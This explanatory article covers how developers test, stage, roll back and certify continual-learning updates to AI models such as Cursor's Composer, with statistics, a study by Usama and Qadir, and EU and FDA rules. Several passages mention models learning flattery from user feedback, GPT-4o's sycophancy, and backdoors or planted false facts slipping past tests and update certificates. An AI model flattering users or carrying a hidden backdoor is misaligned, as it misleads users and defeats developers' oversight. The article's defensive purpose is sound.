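Cursor already tests each new version of Composer before releasing it. These tests can find problems that no filter on single episodes would catch, such as flattery that the model gradually learns from many sincere clicks.

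### The holding store

For each held episode, the developer needs to store the request, the reply, the version of the model that wrote the reply, and any later feedback. Once someone supplies the right answer, the developer can use the episode for training or testing, but not both, because a model trained on the answer may get it right even if the update made it worse at similar requests.

Held cases make good tests because updates change uncertain answers most easily. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained language models on medical or legal questions and measured how often their answers to multiple-choice questions on other subjects changed. The update changed 50–60% of answers where the old model had been almost undecided between two options, but at most 0.4% where it had rated the top option at least 3,000 times as probable as the next.

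Even if a developer keeps uncertain episodes out of training, training on other data can still change the answers the model is uncertain about. The developer has to test those answers to find out whether they got better or worse.

The store misses confident mistakes that nobody flagged. It also provides no test for an episode whose right answer never becomes known.

### How many tasks reveal a two-point fall

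Suppose the current version gets 88% of tasks right and the developer wants to know if a candidate gets only 86%. Both versions attempt the same tasks. If c is the share of tasks on which the result changes, in either direction, and d is the true fall, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (c − d²) / d²

The first constant limits false alarms to 5% of harmless updates, and the second gives an 80% chance of catching a real fall. If the candidate changes 6% of the results from success to failure and 4% from failure to success, c is 0.10 and n is 6.18 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,540. If the two versions attempted different tasks, each would need about 3,490 tasks.

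| Fall to detect | Results that change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 770 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,540 |
| 1 point | 10% | 6,180 |
| 0.5 points | 10% | 24,700 |

Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large takes four times as many test tasks, so accuracy can drift down slowly while every update passes its test. Suppose each update lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points and changes the results on 1% of tasks. A 1,540-task test that compares each version with the previous one would flag 7% of these updates, hardly more than the 5% of harmless updates it would flag. At one update every five hours, accuracy would fall two points in just over eight days. The developer can catch this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, because that comparison measures the accumulated loss.

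Frequent updates also produce frequent false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, updating at Cursor's pace would produce a false alarm about every four days. Reducing the rate to one in 1,000 harmless updates raises the number of tasks needed to detect a two-point fall from 1,540 to about 3,850.

An average over all tasks can hide a fall in accuracy on uncertain cases. If reviewers set aside ten corrected cases a day for testing, the developer has 300 after a month. If an update changes the results on a fifth of them, that is enough cases to detect a fall of about six points. When uncertain requests make up a fifth of traffic, such a fall lowers overall accuracy by 1.3 points, which testing on the 1,540 general tasks would detect about half the time.

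Running more test tasks doesn't reveal a fault that none of them checks for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 or a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

### Releasing to a few users

The developer can first run the candidate in shadow mode, where both versions process the same requests but users see only the current version's replies. This shows which answers would change on real traffic without exposing users to the candidate's mistakes, but it doesn't show how users would react to the new answers. If the candidate can edit files or send emails, it also needs an isolated copy of its environment so that only the current version changes real files or sends real emails.

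A small release can reveal failures that appear only in use, such as a tool that breaks on some users' computers. But each user sees only one version, so the developer can't compare both on the same task. In a service with 1,000 episodes a day, the candidate would handle 50 in a 5% release. Detecting a fall in correct answers from 88% to 86% would take about 1,950 episodes, or 39 days, even if someone checked every answer.

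A service as large as Cursor's Tab has plenty of requests to test on, since 1% of its traffic is four million requests a day. Rare failures are still easy to miss in a short trial. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, the trial needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one. Someone must then recognise the failure, and users won't report a booking they don't know has failed or flattery they enjoy.

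Checking the results repeatedly makes wrong approvals more likely, because each check gives an unacceptable update another chance to pass by luck. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir rechecked a standard test after every five samples. It wrongly approved 33% of updates that were exactly at the permitted limit, although its nominal error rate was 5%. Two tests designed for continuous monitoring wrongly approved 3.3% and 0.05%.

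### Undoing an update

Rollback is quick if the developer has kept the old weights, but it removes every improvement made since. If Cursor rolled back to fix a week-old fault, it could lose more than 30 later versions. The developer must also remove the faulty version's episodes from the training data, or training on them may bring the fault back. Rolling back the weights doesn't delete rules that the model wrote to a separate memory or undo what the model has already done for users.

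Adapters make it possible to undo less. In the most common kind, LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the original weights W stay fixed and the update trains two small matrices whose product is added to them:

new weights = W + BA

If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 in B and A together. The developer can store one adapter per update and undo an update by leaving out its product BA.

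Removing the latest adapter undoes its update cleanly. Removing an older one is riskier, because later adapters were trained with it in place and may depend on it. The developer could instead train every adapter on the same original weights and switch each on only for its own subject. Usama and Qadir tried this, using a judge model to route requests to the updated version. Requests routed elsewhere got the same answers as before, but the judge correctly routed only 63–77% of the requests the update was meant for, so 10–25% of the intended change was lost.

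If only a few episodes in an update turn out to be bad, developers can remove their influence exactly by returning to the last version from before those episodes and repeating all later training without them. SISA, a 2019 method by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, needs less computing. It divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so removing an episode means retraining only one model.

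Most of that saving disappears if the bad episodes are spread out. Twenty bad episodes assigned at random to ten parts would reach 8.8 of them on average. Grouping episodes by user would put an attacker's episodes in one part, unless the attacker had many accounts.

Methods faster than exact retraining train the existing model to forget the bad episodes, but they generally can't guarantee that no influence remains. Even exact retraining leaves an indirect influence if the model's bad replies shaped users' later reactions. To remove that too, the developer has to drop every episode from the affected versions of the model, which is possible only if the store recorded which version produced each episode.

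### Limiting how far an update reaches

Replay mixes older episodes into each update so that the model doesn't forget old skills. If traffic is 90% English and 10% Welsh, 1,000 episodes drawn at random include about 100 in Welsh, while a balanced draw includes 500. Kongsilp's customer-service agents lost skill at phone support while training mostly on airline tasks, and balancing by skill would have given them some phone-support practice. But if only 50 good Welsh episodes exist, a balanced draw repeats each one ten times per update, and the model may memorise them.

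Replay doesn't reliably confine an update to its subject. Usama and Qadir taught a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to classify science and technology news as business. The model did so for 83% of such articles, but it changed 21.8% of its answers to unrelated questions. "Business" had always been option C in training, and most of the changed answers switched to C. Shuffling the options reduced the share of changed answers to 7.9%.

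Replaying the old model's answers or penalising changes to the weights still left 6.5–20.4% of unrelated answers changed in tests of this update and a medical one on two models. Using an adapter at quarter strength reduced this to 4.4–7.5%, but the share of articles refiled rose by only 36–45 percentage points instead of 83.

What mattered was how far the model's probabilities moved on unrelated requests. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

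KL = Σ p(old) × log(p(old) / p(new))

The update can change the model's choice only if the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's two most probable options. That minimum is 0.08 when the old probabilities are 70% and 30%, but only 0.0008 when they are 52% and 48%, which is why uncertain answers change first.

Usama and Qadir therefore add the average KL on ordinary, unlabelled requests to the training loss, a technique they call anchoring. With strong anchoring, the Qwen model learned the news rule almost as well as before but changed only 1.1% of unrelated answers. Penalising KL on the training examples instead prevented the intended change when applied at full strength. Anchoring also removed part of the smaller medical update's benefit on Qwen.

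### Certifying where an update acted

Usama and Qadir's main proposal is a certificate that an update changed only what its developer declared. It works in four steps:

1. Before training, the developer defines the requests that the update is meant to change, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the definition so that nobody can alter it later.
2. The developer trains the candidate.
3. Both versions process ordinary traffic, and the developer counts how often their decisions differ outside the declared area. This rate is the leakage.
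4. The developer issues a certificate once the evidence shows that leakage is below a limit, such as 5%.

The comparison doesn't require knowing the right answers. If leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no change in n requests would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. Allowing for continuous monitoring raises the number of requests needed to 172 for an update with no leakage. Real updates need more because some answers change. On the two main models, the anchored medical, legal and news updates received a 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 requests, while none of the unanchored versions received one.

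Accuracy tests would have missed much of this leakage. The medical update on Qwen raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points, but it changed 9.9% of the answers on those subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. An operator who relied on the old model's legal answers might want to know about such changes.

The certificates also limit drift, because total leakage can't exceed the sum of the leakage from each update. After four unanchored updates in a row, Qwen had changed 19.0% of its answers outside all the declared areas, compared with 4.3% after four anchored ones. But with a limit of 5% per update, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace, and the guarantee no longer rules out any amount of drift.

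A certified update can still be harmful. The certificate doesn't show whether the changes inside the declared area are good, and an update with a backdoor would pass if the trigger never appeared in the sample. A low average can also hide concentrated damage. One update that planted false facts changed only 5.3% of answers outside its declared area, but about 90% of those about related people and things.

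The method doesn't work yet for chatbots. Processing the same requests in different groups changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's long replies, because tiny rounding differences grow as the reply gets longer. The method could not certify any chat update, and Usama and Qadir didn't test models that, like Composer, learn from long exchanges with users.

Two other approaches limit the weights directly. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region around the current weights within which any update provably preserves specified behaviour. This protects only the behaviour the developer has managed to specify. *In-Cell Learning* confines training so that the released 4-bit file never changes. If the model's answers have changed, it still needs new tests, even if its file is the same.

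### What the EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. A coding assistant such as Composer would not normally count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning.

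The Act doesn't specify which measures are enough. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, says the European standard on accuracy and robustness is still under development. Dropping a model's doubtful answers might count as a measure, but a filter that keeps removing requests in Welsh could itself create a feedback loop.

The Act also normally requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the developer determined the changes at the first assessment and documented them. A developer could plausibly declare limits on what the system may learn, but a plan to learn whatever users teach it would be hard to assess in advance.

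These duties are not yet in force. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 43 is not in the postponed sections, but its assessments check compliance with requirements that are.

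In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan will probably need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance reissued in August 2025 still covers only changes made exactly as planned.

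In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of a patient monitor plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. If the retrained model can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application to advertise that improvement, because it falls outside the plan.

The plans can include automatic updates, for which the FDA suggests clear limits on how far the device may change. When the guidance appeared in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning they couldn't change over time.

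The FDA's recommended tests closely match the sequence above. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which helps catch slow drift. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and doesn't implement the change. The FDA also suggests that makers consider in advance when to roll back an update.

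Neither set of rules calls for suspending updates whenever the model is uncertain. The FDA's nearest equivalent stops a change that has failed its tests, regardless of the confidence scores of the episodes used to make it. For doubtful data, the questions the guidance lists for makers to consider include how to handle cases whose right answer is unclear or missing, and how to limit the harm to training and testing if quality checks exclude some of the data.
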